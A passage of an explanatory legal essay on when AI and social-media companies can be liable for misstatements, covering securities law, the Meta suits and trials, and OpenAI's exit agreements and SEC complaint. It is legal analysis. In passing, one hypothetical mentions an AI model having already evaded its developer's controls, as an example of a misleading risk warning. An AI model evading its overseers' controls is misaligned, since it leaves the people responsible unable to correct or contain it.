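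For an AI developer, the equivalent would be "We believe this model is safe to release." That would mislead investors if nobody had tested the model, and probably if the whole safety team had advised against releasing it. It would not mislead them just because one evaluator out of seven had objected, which is often the position of an outvoted insider. Zuckerberg's testimony that he did not believe his platform harmed children was also an opinion.

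### Silence

The clearest authority on corporate silence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% limit for ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. In 2018, it announced that it had lost storage business, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell by 41%.

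SEC rules require companies to disclose known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue, and an investor argued that Macquarie's failure to do so was fraud. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, ruling that investors cannot sue under the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 over a "pure omission", even when another rule required the disclosure. They have to identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading.

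If an AI developer fails a cyberattack test and makes no statement that bears on the result, investors can't sue over a half-truth. Haugen's complaint about human trafficking would have been weak as a private suit for this reason. Investors may have a claim if the developer announces that "external testers found no serious problems" but omits its own failed test.

Companies can still be punished for some omissions after *Macquarie*. Patterson Belknap's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* notes that the SEC can bring a case when a company leaves required information out of its reports. Investors can also sue under a different law, Section 11 of the Securities Act, when required facts are missing from a registration statement, the document a company files to sell shares to the public.

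### Forecasts and promises

AI companies often talk about the future, and the law treats predictions and plans leniently. The 1995 Act created a "safe harbor" in the U.S. Code that covers financial projections and management's "plans and objectives", including those for products. "We will finish our safety tests before we release the next model" would therefore count as a forward-looking statement.

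A company has two main defences against a private suit over such a statement. It is protected if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. Even without adequate warnings, it is protected if the investors fail to prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement knowing it was false, and proving recklessness is not enough. Because the law joins these defences with "or", many courts have let meaningful warnings protect a company whatever its executives knew.

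The warnings must still be meaningful, and internal documents can help show that they were not. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), investors complained that Baxter, a medical-products company, had repeated the same cautions while its problems changed. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighbouring states, refused to dismiss the suit because, without Baxter's files, it could not tell whether the company had warned investors about the risks it considered important. Comparing an AI developer's internal list of its most serious risks with its published warnings could be just as useful.

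Congress limited the safe harbor to companies that already have to file regular reports with the SEC, so a private AI developer cannot use it. A company also cannot use it for statements connected with its first public offering of shares. In *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, Rose finds it unsurprising that companies going public do not share their projections with the public. The safe harbor does not protect a company in a case brought by the SEC, and a company generally loses it for three years after a court or agency finds that the company violated the anti-fraud laws.

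Private companies still have an older, judge-made defence called "bespeaks caution". Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) explains that the defence generally requires enough cautionary language and no intent to deceive. The Third Circuit applied it in 1993 to the bonds that financed Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The company had said it believed the casino would earn enough to repay the debt, but had also warned bondholders at length that it might not.

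These defences do not protect false claims about the present. If a developer says "we have set aside the staff and will finish testing by June", the June date is a forecast, but an insider can check the claim about staff against the staff list.

Warnings can be misleading if they present something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018, Google's staff found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. According to the investors who later sued, staff sent senior executives a memo warning that disclosing the problem would attract regulators. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then reported no material change in its risks. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, let the main claims proceed in 2021. An AI developer could face similar claims if it wrote "our models could evade our controls" after one had already done so.

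### Whose knowledge counts

In the example of the failed test, the researcher knew that the chief executive's statement was false. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the law would treat the company as knowing it too if her memo went no further than her team leader, and the appeals courts give different answers.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, took a narrow view in *Southland v. INSpire* (2004). It considers what was known by the officials who made, ordered or approved the statement, or supplied information for it, rather than the combined knowledge of all employees. The Sixth Circuit, in a 2014 case that also involved Omnicare, added people who prepared or reviewed the statement and senior managers who ratified or tolerated it. In both courts, it would matter a great deal whether the researcher had helped prepare the April presentation.

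The Seventh Circuit is more open to a claim that names no guilty executive. When *Tellabs* returned to that court in 2008, Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. He reasoned that someone senior enough to know the announcement was false must have approved it, even if investors could not say who. In *Glazer Capital v. Magistri* (2008), the Ninth Circuit accepted that this reasoning might apply to an important and dramatically false statement, but not to the claims in that case.

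The Second Circuit also allows such an inference, but it dismissed a suit with facts quite close to those in the AI example. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), investors sued over surgical gowns that had failed tests of their protection against infection. Three employees knew about the problems and, according to the investors, had told senior executives. The court found no "connective tissue" between what these employees knew and what the company said in public.

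A claim that one AI model passed one test is also much less dramatic than the claim in Posner's example of the million SUVs, and could easily be an honest mistake by an executive who had read an outdated summary. An unpleasant side effect of the narrow rules is that executives may be safer if they do not ask questions. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as recklessness, but investors would have to show that the executive had some reason to suspect bad news.

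### Which AI companies the securities laws reach

Rule 10b-5 applies to private companies such as Nate because it covers "any person" and "any security". In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million, under the anti-fraud laws. The rule also applies to a private AI developer when it buys back its employees' shares.

Being listed mainly increases the number of a company's statements that the rule can cover. A false statement breaks the rule only if it is "in connection with" the purchase or sale of a security. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a mining company had played down rumours of a major ore discovery in a press release. The Second Circuit held that a public statement meets the requirement if the company makes it in a way reasonably calculated to influence investors, even if the company is not trading. A listed developer's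 blog post about safety tests can meet this standard on any day, because people are always trading its shares. Someone challenging a private developer's post would have to connect it to a particular sale.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years, and SpaceX joined them in 2026. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that SpaceX's AI revenue, which includes the Grok chatbot and computing leases, nearly tripled to $7.6 billion and overtook revenue from its Starlink satellite service. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a report for the quarter that ended on 30 September, SpaceX invokes the 1995 Act for statements about its AI products and data centres. It adds that its discussion of risks "is not an indication that any such risks have occurred". Given the Google+ case, SpaceX would be unwise to rely on that sentence if one of those risks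 had already occurred.

Anthropic disclosed its third-quarter results in the amended registration statement of 2 November 2026. Revenue rose to $17 billion, but the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If the final registration statement contained a material falsehood, people who bought shares in the offering have a stronger claim under Section 11 than under Rule 10b-5. They can sue the company without proving scienter, so even an innocent error can make it liable. Anthropic could not use the safe harbor for forecasts in the offering, but it can use it for forecasts in its later reports.

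The registration statement warns of existential risks, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems of controlling AI as routine. This is a reasonable criticism of emphasis, but not yet a misstatement claim. An insider would need specific evidence, such as a test result or an internal risk estimate, showing that a sentence in the filing was false or misleading.

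OpenAI was still private in early December 2026. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company submitted preliminary paperwork to the SEC in June, but outsiders can't compare a confidential filing with internal documents. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports the delay. Until OpenAI lists its shares, a securities claim against it has to concern what it told the people who bought or sold its shares privately.

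### Consumer-protection law

State consumer-protection laws allow misstatement claims that don't involve investors. Under New York's General Business Law, a company can be liable for a materially misleading practice aimed at consumers even if it did not intend to deceive them. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state attorney general must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone at the company knew it was false. If the AI developer had told its subscribers that the model "passed all our safety tests", neither state would need to prove that the researcher's memo had reached the chief executive.

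The memo would still be useful because it proves the statement was false. Evidence of knowledge can also persuade a judge to impose a larger penalty. California allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted each of 100,000 subscribers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $250 million. Courts have wide discretion over the count and usually award far less than the maximum.

These laws work best for claims about a product that people buy. It is less clear how far they cover a company's statements about its general conduct. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist accused Nike of using press releases and letters to university officials to lie about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate and that the constitution protected its speech. California's Supreme Court ruled that because Nike had made factual claims about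 its own operations to promote its sales, the statements were commercial speech, which the state can punish if it is false. An AI company that describes its safety tests to win customers could face the same argument, but testimony to Congress or a research paper would be harder to treat as advertising.

Puffery is a defence here as well, and a private plaintiff usually has to show an injury. Kasky could sue without having lost anything, but in 2004 California's voters required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. Attorneys general can sue without an injured customer, and several have used these laws against Meta. The laws generally do not offer insiders the kind of award that the SEC can pay. Some newer statutes, including California's SB 53, prohibit certain false statements about AI safety whether or not the company was trying to sell anything.

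## What became of the claims against Facebook and Meta

Facebook had already settled one misstatement claim before Haugen copied her documents. In July 2019, it agreed to a $100 million penalty over Cambridge Analytica. The SEC's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors About the Risks* (2019) summarises the allegations. Cambridge Analytica paid an academic researcher to collect Facebook data. He used it to create personality scores for about 30 million Americans and, against Facebook's rules, also gave the company the underlying data. Facebook discovered this in 2015 but continued to tell investors until March 2018 that users' data "may be improperly accessed, used or disclosed".

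This comparison takes very little judgment because the warning and Facebook's internal knowledge concerned the same data over the same period. The word "may" was misleading because the misuse had already happened. Investors evidently cared, since the share price dropped when Facebook disclosed the incident.

The settlement is weaker evidence of anyone's intentions, because the SEC charged Facebook under provisions that require only negligence. The SEC alleged that the company had no procedure for checking its disclosures to investors against what its own investigation had found. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The penalty was less than Facebook's average daily revenue in 2018.

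Investors sued over the same warnings. According to *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*, an account by their lawyers at BLB&G, Facebook lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in July 2018, when it reported slowing growth. A district judge dismissed the suit in 2019 and again in 2020, but the Ninth Circuit later revived part of it. Facebook then asked the Supreme Court to rule that a company need not mention a past event in its risk warnings if it poses no known threat to the business.

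The justices heard the case in November 2024 and dismissed it 16 days later. The US Supreme Court's two-sentence order in *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) gives no reason except that the Court should not have taken the case. BCLP's *U.S. Supreme Court Changes Its Mind, Will Not Decide Facebook Dispute* (2024) explains that the dismissal left the Ninth Circuit's decision standing. The investors could proceed with their suit, though no court had found that Facebook defrauded them.

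### The SEC and Haugen's complaints

The SEC has announced no charges against the company over Haugen's complaints, and there is no public record of it taking any other action on them. Because the agency usually keeps its investigations confidential, outsiders can't tell whether it looked into the complaints and found too little to act on, or never opened a case.

Charges now look unlikely. The SEC generally has five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty. For Zuckerberg's testimony of March 2021, that period ended in March 2026, unless Meta agreed to extend it. The agency has longer to recover profits from intentional fraud, but it would have to prove the intent that experts doubted in 2021.

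### The investors' suit built on her documents

Shareholders sued instead, in a class action that Ohio's public employees' pension fund brought in late 2021. MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Securities Fraud Suit Over Statements About Content, Teen Safety* reports that the suit drew largely on Haugen's information. The investors challenged 60 statements. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided which of these challenges could go forward.

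| Subject | Statements challenged | Statements that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Equal enforcement of the rules, and cross-check | 16 | 2 |
| The ranking algorithm and content moderation | 23 | 0 |
| Instagram's effect on young users | 17 | 12 |
| Duplicate accounts | 4 | 0 |

This is nearly the reverse of what the securities lawyers had expected. Fischer had called the complaint about user numbers the strongest, but the judge dismissed the claims over all four statements about them. The internal study covered about 5,000 new accounts, and the investors had not shown that its results applied to Facebook's users in general. Facebook had also warned that its estimates of duplicate accounts might be far off. The most successful complaint was the one about teenagers, which Rosenfeld thought the SEC would not traditionally look at.

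The cross-check result is more surprising because Facebook's own reviewers had written that the company was not doing what it said in public. Martínez-Olguín still dismissed 14 of the 16 statements. The investors had quoted the internal documents from The Wall Street Journal's articles without saying who wrote them, who received them or what they covered. The two statements that survived both said, in effect, that cross-check applied only in limited cases. For these, the investors could also cite a report in which the Oversight Board, a body that reviews Facebook's moderation decisions, said the company had not been fully forthcoming.

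A damning sentence disclosed by an insider is much stronger evidence in court if it comes with a date, an author and a list of recipients. Redacting the names of junior staff protects them, but it can also remove the details a judge will ask for.

The claims about hate speech had similar gaps. The investors relied on an undated analysis by an unnamed author to dispute Facebook's statement that it proactively detected about 97% of the hate speech it removed. They also cited the estimate that Facebook acted on as little as 3 to 5% of hate speech. Judge Martínez-Olguín wrote that this estimate, even if considered, would not contradict the company's claim that the prevalence of hate speech was falling. She rejected a few other statements as too vague, including one about "taking significant steps" against misinformation.

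Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, was asked about the mental health of teenage girls and said that research had found small positive and small negative effects. The judge treated this as a statement of fact, partly because he had not said "I think" or "I believe". She found that the investors had described enough contrary internal research for the claim to proceed.

She was stricter when the research and the statement were about different things. Mosseri had also said that there was little research on whether social media was good for children under 13. The investors' claim over that statement failed because they had cited only studies of teenagers. Another claim failed because he had been talking about Facebook, and the research was about Instagram.

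None of this settles what the Instagram survey showed. At this stage a judge has to assume that the investors' factual allegations are true, so Martínez-Olguín did not examine how few girls had answered the question behind the "1 in 3" slide, a point Meta can still raise.

The investors also had to show that executives knew about the research. Every employee could open it, and a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg had cited it, but this was insufficient because the investors had not described the contents in enough detail. The judge kept Zuckerberg and two other executives in this part of the case because they had discussed the company's research publicly, which suggested that they knew its findings. She dismissed the claims against Mosseri personally because he had referred only to outside research. This gives executives an awkward incentive to avoid mentioning the company's studies, since discussing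 them in detail puts them at greater legal risk.

The investors may find it harder to prove financial loss later in the case. They point out that Meta's shares fell by $16.78 after Haugen's television interview, which aired on a Sunday. The next day, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp also went offline for about six hours. The judge found the timing sufficient for the suit to continue, but a jury would need some way to separate the effects of the two events on the share price.

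BLB&G, the investors' law firm, writes in *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation* that the court denied Meta's motion "in substantial part". That description is generous, since the denial covered only 14 of 60 statements. The firm's page lists the case as in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, so the investors can now seek the names and dates they lacked in 2024.

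### The trials of 2026

State attorneys general and private plaintiffs got further than the SEC did. Juries and judges made four major decisions against Meta in 2026, two about deception and two about harm.

| Decision | What it established | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury, March | Meta misled young users about the risks of its platforms | $375 million |
| Los Angeles jury, March | Negligent design harmed one young woman | $6 million, of which Meta's share was $4.2 million |
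| New Mexico judge, August | Meta's platforms contributed substantially to a youth mental health crisis | $567 million |
| New Mexico jury and judge, September and October | Facebook misled users about privacy, hate speech and other subjects | $25 billion |

News reports did not always distinguish deception from harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the first New Mexico jury had decided Meta "knowingly harmed children's mental health". The judge later wrote, in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), that the jury had considered a narrower question, whether Meta's statements and omissions had accurately disclosed the risks of its platforms. To avoid confusing the jurors, he kept most of the evidence about statewide harm for a second phase, which he decided himself.

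He did ask the jurors to estimate how many people the deception had affected, meaning New Mexicans under 18 who used a platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. The jury estimated 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026) reported that the state had wanted about $2.1 billion and that Meta planned to appeal.

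Arturo Béjar, who had run an engineering team at the company responsible for protecting users, told the jurors that the product was very good at connecting people with their interests, including adults whose interest was "little girls". Other witnesses described a 2018 internal report that called features such as autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like". The judge's findings also cite a June 2019 internal document stating that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers". In a 2020 chat, an employee attributed 80% of the prohibited connections between adults and minors to a feature that suggests people the user may know.

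Documents like these describe what the product did, so they are stronger evidence than the survey Haugen's lawyers relied on, which recorded how girls thought it had affected them.

The August ruling required proof of causation. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, the kind of claim a state might bring against a factory that pollutes a town's air. One of its experts, Zachary Ward, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students and estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that the scientific studies did not definitively establish causation. This was a reasonable objection to any survey from a single year, since unhappiness may also lead teenagers to use social media more. The judge thought their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the survey together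 with longer-term studies, experiments and the testimony of doctors and teachers.

Ward's estimate of the number of children harmed covered all social media, with no separate figure for Instagram or Facebook. The judge acknowledged that teenagers used YouTube and TikTok more, but he held that Meta could be a substantial cause of the harm without being the only one. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment. He cited the jury's verdict on deception in concluding that Meta had behaved unreasonably, though he wrote that the state had also proved unreasonable conduct in other ways.

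One of his findings bears on the dispute about hate speech figures. Facebook had defended its 94% figure partly by pointing to the prevalence estimates it also published. The New Mexico judge found that Meta's regular enforcement reports, which contain such estimates, did not correct what the company had told the public about risks to young people. Users could not easily find the reports, and an expert testified that they measured Meta's ability to detect problems rather than how common the problems were. The finding would not necessarily carry over to a securities case, because an investor might reasonably be expected to read more of a company's reports than a 14-year-old would.

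The Los Angeles trial was about injury to one person, a 20-year-old woman called K.G.M. in court papers, who said that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. The jurors had to decide whether Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, had designed or run their platforms negligently, whether they had failed to warn of the dangers, and whether this was a substantial factor in harming her. They saw an internal document arguing that to win over teenagers, Instagram had to "bring them in as tweens". Meta blamed difficulties in her life unrelated to Instagram. The jury found both companies liable on 25 March, the day after the first New Mexico verdict. K.G.M. did not have to identify a false statement, but unlike anyone in the deception cases, she had to open her medical and family history to the defence.

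### The $25 billion judgment

New Mexico's second case is the largest success so far for a misstatement claim against Meta. The state sued in 2021 over what Facebook had told its users. Hendricks (2026) reports in *Potential $219 billion penalty* that the jury considered statements about users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of the rules and the company's response to Cambridge Analytica. It found wilful violations in all five categories. Misinformation, hate speech and equal enforcement overlap with Haugen's complaints. The federal judge had dismissed most of the investors' claims on those three subjects two years earlier.

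Procedure partly explains the difference. The federal judge had to decide whether investors who had not yet seen Meta's files had pleaded enough detail. The New Mexico jury decided after a full trial, under a consumer protection law.

The best comparison of what Facebook said with what it knew concerned its promise, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, to tell users when apps misused their data. According to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026), Judge Francis Mathew found that Facebook had notified the users of only two apps out of thousands. He also found that the company had kept making promises after its employees warned that it could not keep them. Without those warnings, Facebook might have argued that it had intended to keep its promises but failed. Mathew also quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should get a chance to change their privacy settings,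 "but obviously don't encourage it".

The size of the penalty is much harder to defend than the verdict. The jury found 26 of 29 statements misleading and multiplied that number by the statements' potential audience in the state (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). This produced almost 43.9 million violations, or about 1.7 million per statement, in a state that had 1.4 million active Facebook users in 2020. At $5,000 per violation, the maximum penalty was about $219 billion. Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

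Meta objected that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. A misstatement claim under consumer law may not need such proof, but without it a court has no obvious way to decide how much the company should pay. Eric Goldman, a law professor, asked how many times the same company could dupe one person. If Mathew had counted each of the 1.4 million users once, the maximum would have been $7 billion. The jury in the child-safety case counted 75,000 people, including only young people whose decision to use a platform depended on what they knew.

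Legal experts told Knauth and Novak Jones that Meta had a strong argument for a reduction. The company says it is confident of winning an appeal. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, expected the appeal to take three or four years, with interest running at 15% a year. Meta paid $459 million in the summer of 2026 to resolve cases from 46 other states and two territories.

### Later insiders at Twitter and WhatsApp

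Other insiders at social media companies have made similar claims, with fewer results so far. With help from Whistleblower Aid, Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, complained to the SEC and other agencies in 2022 that the company had misled regulators and investors about its poor security. Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and called his account a false narrative. Elon Musk cited the allegations when he tried to get out of his $44 billion agreement to buy Twitter, but he completed the purchase before any court ruled on them, and the SEC has announced no charges over them. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and that the company punished him for reporting such problems, including to the SEC. Meta denied this and cited his poor performance,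 and the Labor Department had already dismissed his retaliation complaint. Baig's suit relies on a law that protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting shareholder fraud, so he could win without proving that Meta misled anyone.

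## Exit agreements at OpenAI and the 2024 complaint to the SEC

Haugen's confidentiality agreement with Facebook acknowledged that she could talk to the SEC. In 2024, anonymous whistleblowers told the agency that OpenAI's agreements lacked this kind of exception and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Terms like these can prevent misstatement claims by keeping people outside the company from seeing the internal record.

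### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

The news site Vox revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement on 17 May 2024, and Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted the main ones on his blog the same day. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

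Vested equity is the part of an employee's stake in the company that she has already earned by working there long enough. Business Insider reported that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, and quoted a California employment lawyer who called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI also pressed people to sign quickly. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, OpenAI warned by email that not signing "could impact your equity". When another refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, the company told him that he would be excluded from future share sales. Because OpenAI was private, the sales it occasionally organised were employees' main way to sell their shares, so he could have been left with shares he was unable to sell.

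A ban on criticism goes further than an ordinary confidentiality agreement, which protects trade secrets. Suppose an AI company publishes a rule that it will test every model for a month, then publishes a report showing that it tested one for only a week. A former employee who pointed this out would disclose nothing confidential, but under terms like OpenAI's she could lose her equity.

The ban on mentioning the agreement also made silence hard to interpret. If ten researchers leave a company and none complains, outsiders may reasonably conclude that there was little to complain about. They would think differently if they knew that all ten could lose a great deal of money by complaining, but the ban would prevent the researchers from telling them.

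Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who later signed the Right to Warn letter, refused to sign the exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. An SEC award could in theory have replaced it, but the agency would have had to collect about $6.7 million because of his information at the maximum award rate of 30%, or about $20 million at the minimum rate of 10%.

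Within a week of the first story, OpenAI said it was removing the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit documents and would never cancel vested equity. It also released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

### The complaint to the SEC

The whistleblowers filed their complaint in June 2024, after these changes. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed it on 1 July with a seven-page letter to SEC chair Gary Gensler. The Washington Post obtained the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and made it public on 13 July in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024). The complaint itself is still confidential.

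Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists the four violations that Kohn alleged in the letter:

- the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- staff needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities;
- staff had to keep secret the agreements that contained these terms;
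- staff had to waive the awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

A waiver of awards leaves people free to report, but it takes away the money that might make the risk to their careers bearable.

Kohn relied mainly on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011 after Congress created its whistleblower programme. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with the SEC's staff about a possible securities violation. That includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such communication. The rule makes an exception for some information that lawyers hold about their clients.

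The SEC's whistleblower rule is much easier to enforce than the law against securities fraud. It does not require intent to impede whistleblowers, as the law firm Allen Matkins points out in *What, If Anything, Impedes The SEC's Whistleblower Rule?* It also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid the SEC $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees waive their whistleblower awards.

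OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy preserved employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already changed its exit process. Neither point is a complete defence. In 2015, in the first case under the rule, the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR even though it had agreed to correct its confidentiality statement and to contact employees who had signed it. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023, partly because it told its staff in 2017 that they could speak to regulators but did not change its employment agreements until 2019.

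The complaint challenged the legality of OpenAI's exit agreements, whereas Haugen alleged misstatements. Kohn needed the wording of the agreements and evidence that OpenAI had asked people to sign them, but he did not need to find a false statement, show what an executive knew, or explain why investors would care. A regulator can therefore check the complaint largely by reading the contracts, which the whistleblowers attached. Even if every allegation is correct, the complaint does not show that OpenAI misled anyone about safety, because a company can have unlawful exit agreements and still describe its safety tests accurately.

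In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, Kohn (2024) asked the SEC to investigate any "underlying issues or misconduct" that the agreements had deterred employees from disclosing, but he did not identify any. A hurried reader of the news coverage might conclude that the whistleblowers had given the SEC evidence of AI's risks. The Washington Post's headline was about staff "sharing dangers", and ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* carried a report about workers speaking out on the risks of AI.

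Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so it does not help an employee who wants to show a reporter the results of a biological weapons test.

Kohn told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC has since announced no action against OpenAI over the agreements. It still has time to seek penalties, because the usual five-year limit would not expire until 2029 for agreements that OpenAI used in early 2024.

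In a letter to Altman, Senator Grassley (2024) also requested the revised agreements, details of any SEC investigations, and a record of every request employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. That record could show how the consent requirement worked in practice, but an empty one would be ambiguous, since employees may have had nothing to report or the requirement may have deterred them from asking.

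Grassley's staff had asked OpenAI for records twice in July, and the company had not provided them by the time of his letter, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). A spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms "for all current and former employees" in May. This statement was broader than the May announcement, which excluded people whose agreements bound both sides.

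### What Altman's signature proves

The exit agreements led to a misstatement claim about what Sam Altman had known. On 18 May 2024, the day after the first Vox story, he wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling it, apologised, and said that he "did not know this was happening" and should have.

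Vox then published company documents that made this harder to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held OpenAI's equity. Under one clause, departing employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the same condition. Gizmodo concluded that the documents "suggest Altman did know".

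The signed documents certainly show that Altman had the opportunity to know about the clause. A signature on a genuine document shows that somebody put at least the signature page in front of him and that he accepted the terms on the company's behalf. The law generally holds people to what they sign, whether or not they have read it. But Altman's statement was about what he knew, and executives sign many long documents written by their lawyers. He might not have read the clause, or he might have read it and forgotten it over the next 13 months, in which case his statement would have been wrong but not a lie.

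It also matters what Altman meant by "this". If he meant that OpenAI had the power to cancel vested equity, the incorporation papers are good evidence against him. If he meant that staff were using that power to press people into signing, the papers are much weaker evidence, because they do not record what anyone wrote to departing employees. An email in which a lawyer explained the clause to Altman would help show that he knew about the power, and a complaint from a departing employee that reached him would help show that he knew about the pressure. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses got into the papers without his knowledge, and the company did not answer directly, which was a poor response but does not prove that he had read them.

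The evidence against Kwon is different. He signed a letter that was easier to understand than a set of incorporation papers, and he told employees that his team had caught the problem about a month earlier. He took responsibility for not catching it sooner. His message shows that some people at OpenAI knew about the provision before Vox published anything.

Altman's other claim is easier to criticise, because a reader can check it against the emails without knowing what he had read. He wrote in August, as he had in May, that OpenAI had never used its right to cancel vested equity. This may well be literally true, but OpenAI's staff had warned people that their equity was at risk, and according to Vox, most of them gave in and signed. If the warning was enough, the company had no need to cancel anyone's equity. The claim looks like a half-truth because it leaves out the most important fact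 about the right, which is that staff used it to press people to sign.

In August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan made a broader version of the claim in a letter to Altman about a "discrepancy between your public comments and reports of OpenAI's actions", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024). A securities case would be difficult because Altman was speaking to employees and the public. Many employees owned OpenAI equity, but a lawyer would have to connect his words to a particular purchase or sale.

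### Markov's declaration

In court papers, one former employee accused Altman of lying about this. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots and the mission that had attracted them. Under the original exit terms, any of them who had signed would have risked their equity by joining the brief.

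Todor Markov, a researcher who had since moved to Anthropic, added a three-page declaration. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes its main accusations. Markov wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the exit agreements and how involved he was in them. He also called OpenAI's charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff but provided "no real check" on the company's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the charter, OpenAI promised to use AGI for everyone's benefit, prioritise safety research and avoid a dangerous race.

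These accusations are not equally easy to check:

| What Markov alleged | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| Altman lied to employees about the exit agreements | Recordings or messages showing what he told them, and earlier correspondence showing what he knew |
| The charter placed no real check on OpenAI | Board minutes and launch decisions, which would show whether the charter ever delayed or changed anything |
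| The charter was a façade "all along" | Private messages from the people who wrote it in 2018 |
| The plan for a for-profit restructuring broke the charter's core commitments | The charter and the plan, both public, though people can disagree about what the charter required |

Markov was well placed to say what Altman had told employees, but less so to say what Altman had known, because a researcher would not normally see what lawyers send to the chief executive. His view that Altman was probably also lying about the charter was an inference from the first accusation.

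The "smoke screen" accusation combines a claim about results with a claim about motives. If OpenAI's records contained no decision that had turned out differently because of the charter, that would support Markov on the results, but it would not show that the founders had intended that outcome. People can sincerely make a commitment and later drop it under commercial pressure. The restructuring is also weaker evidence than it was when he cited it. OpenAI told Goldman that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", and in May 2025 it gave up the plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business.

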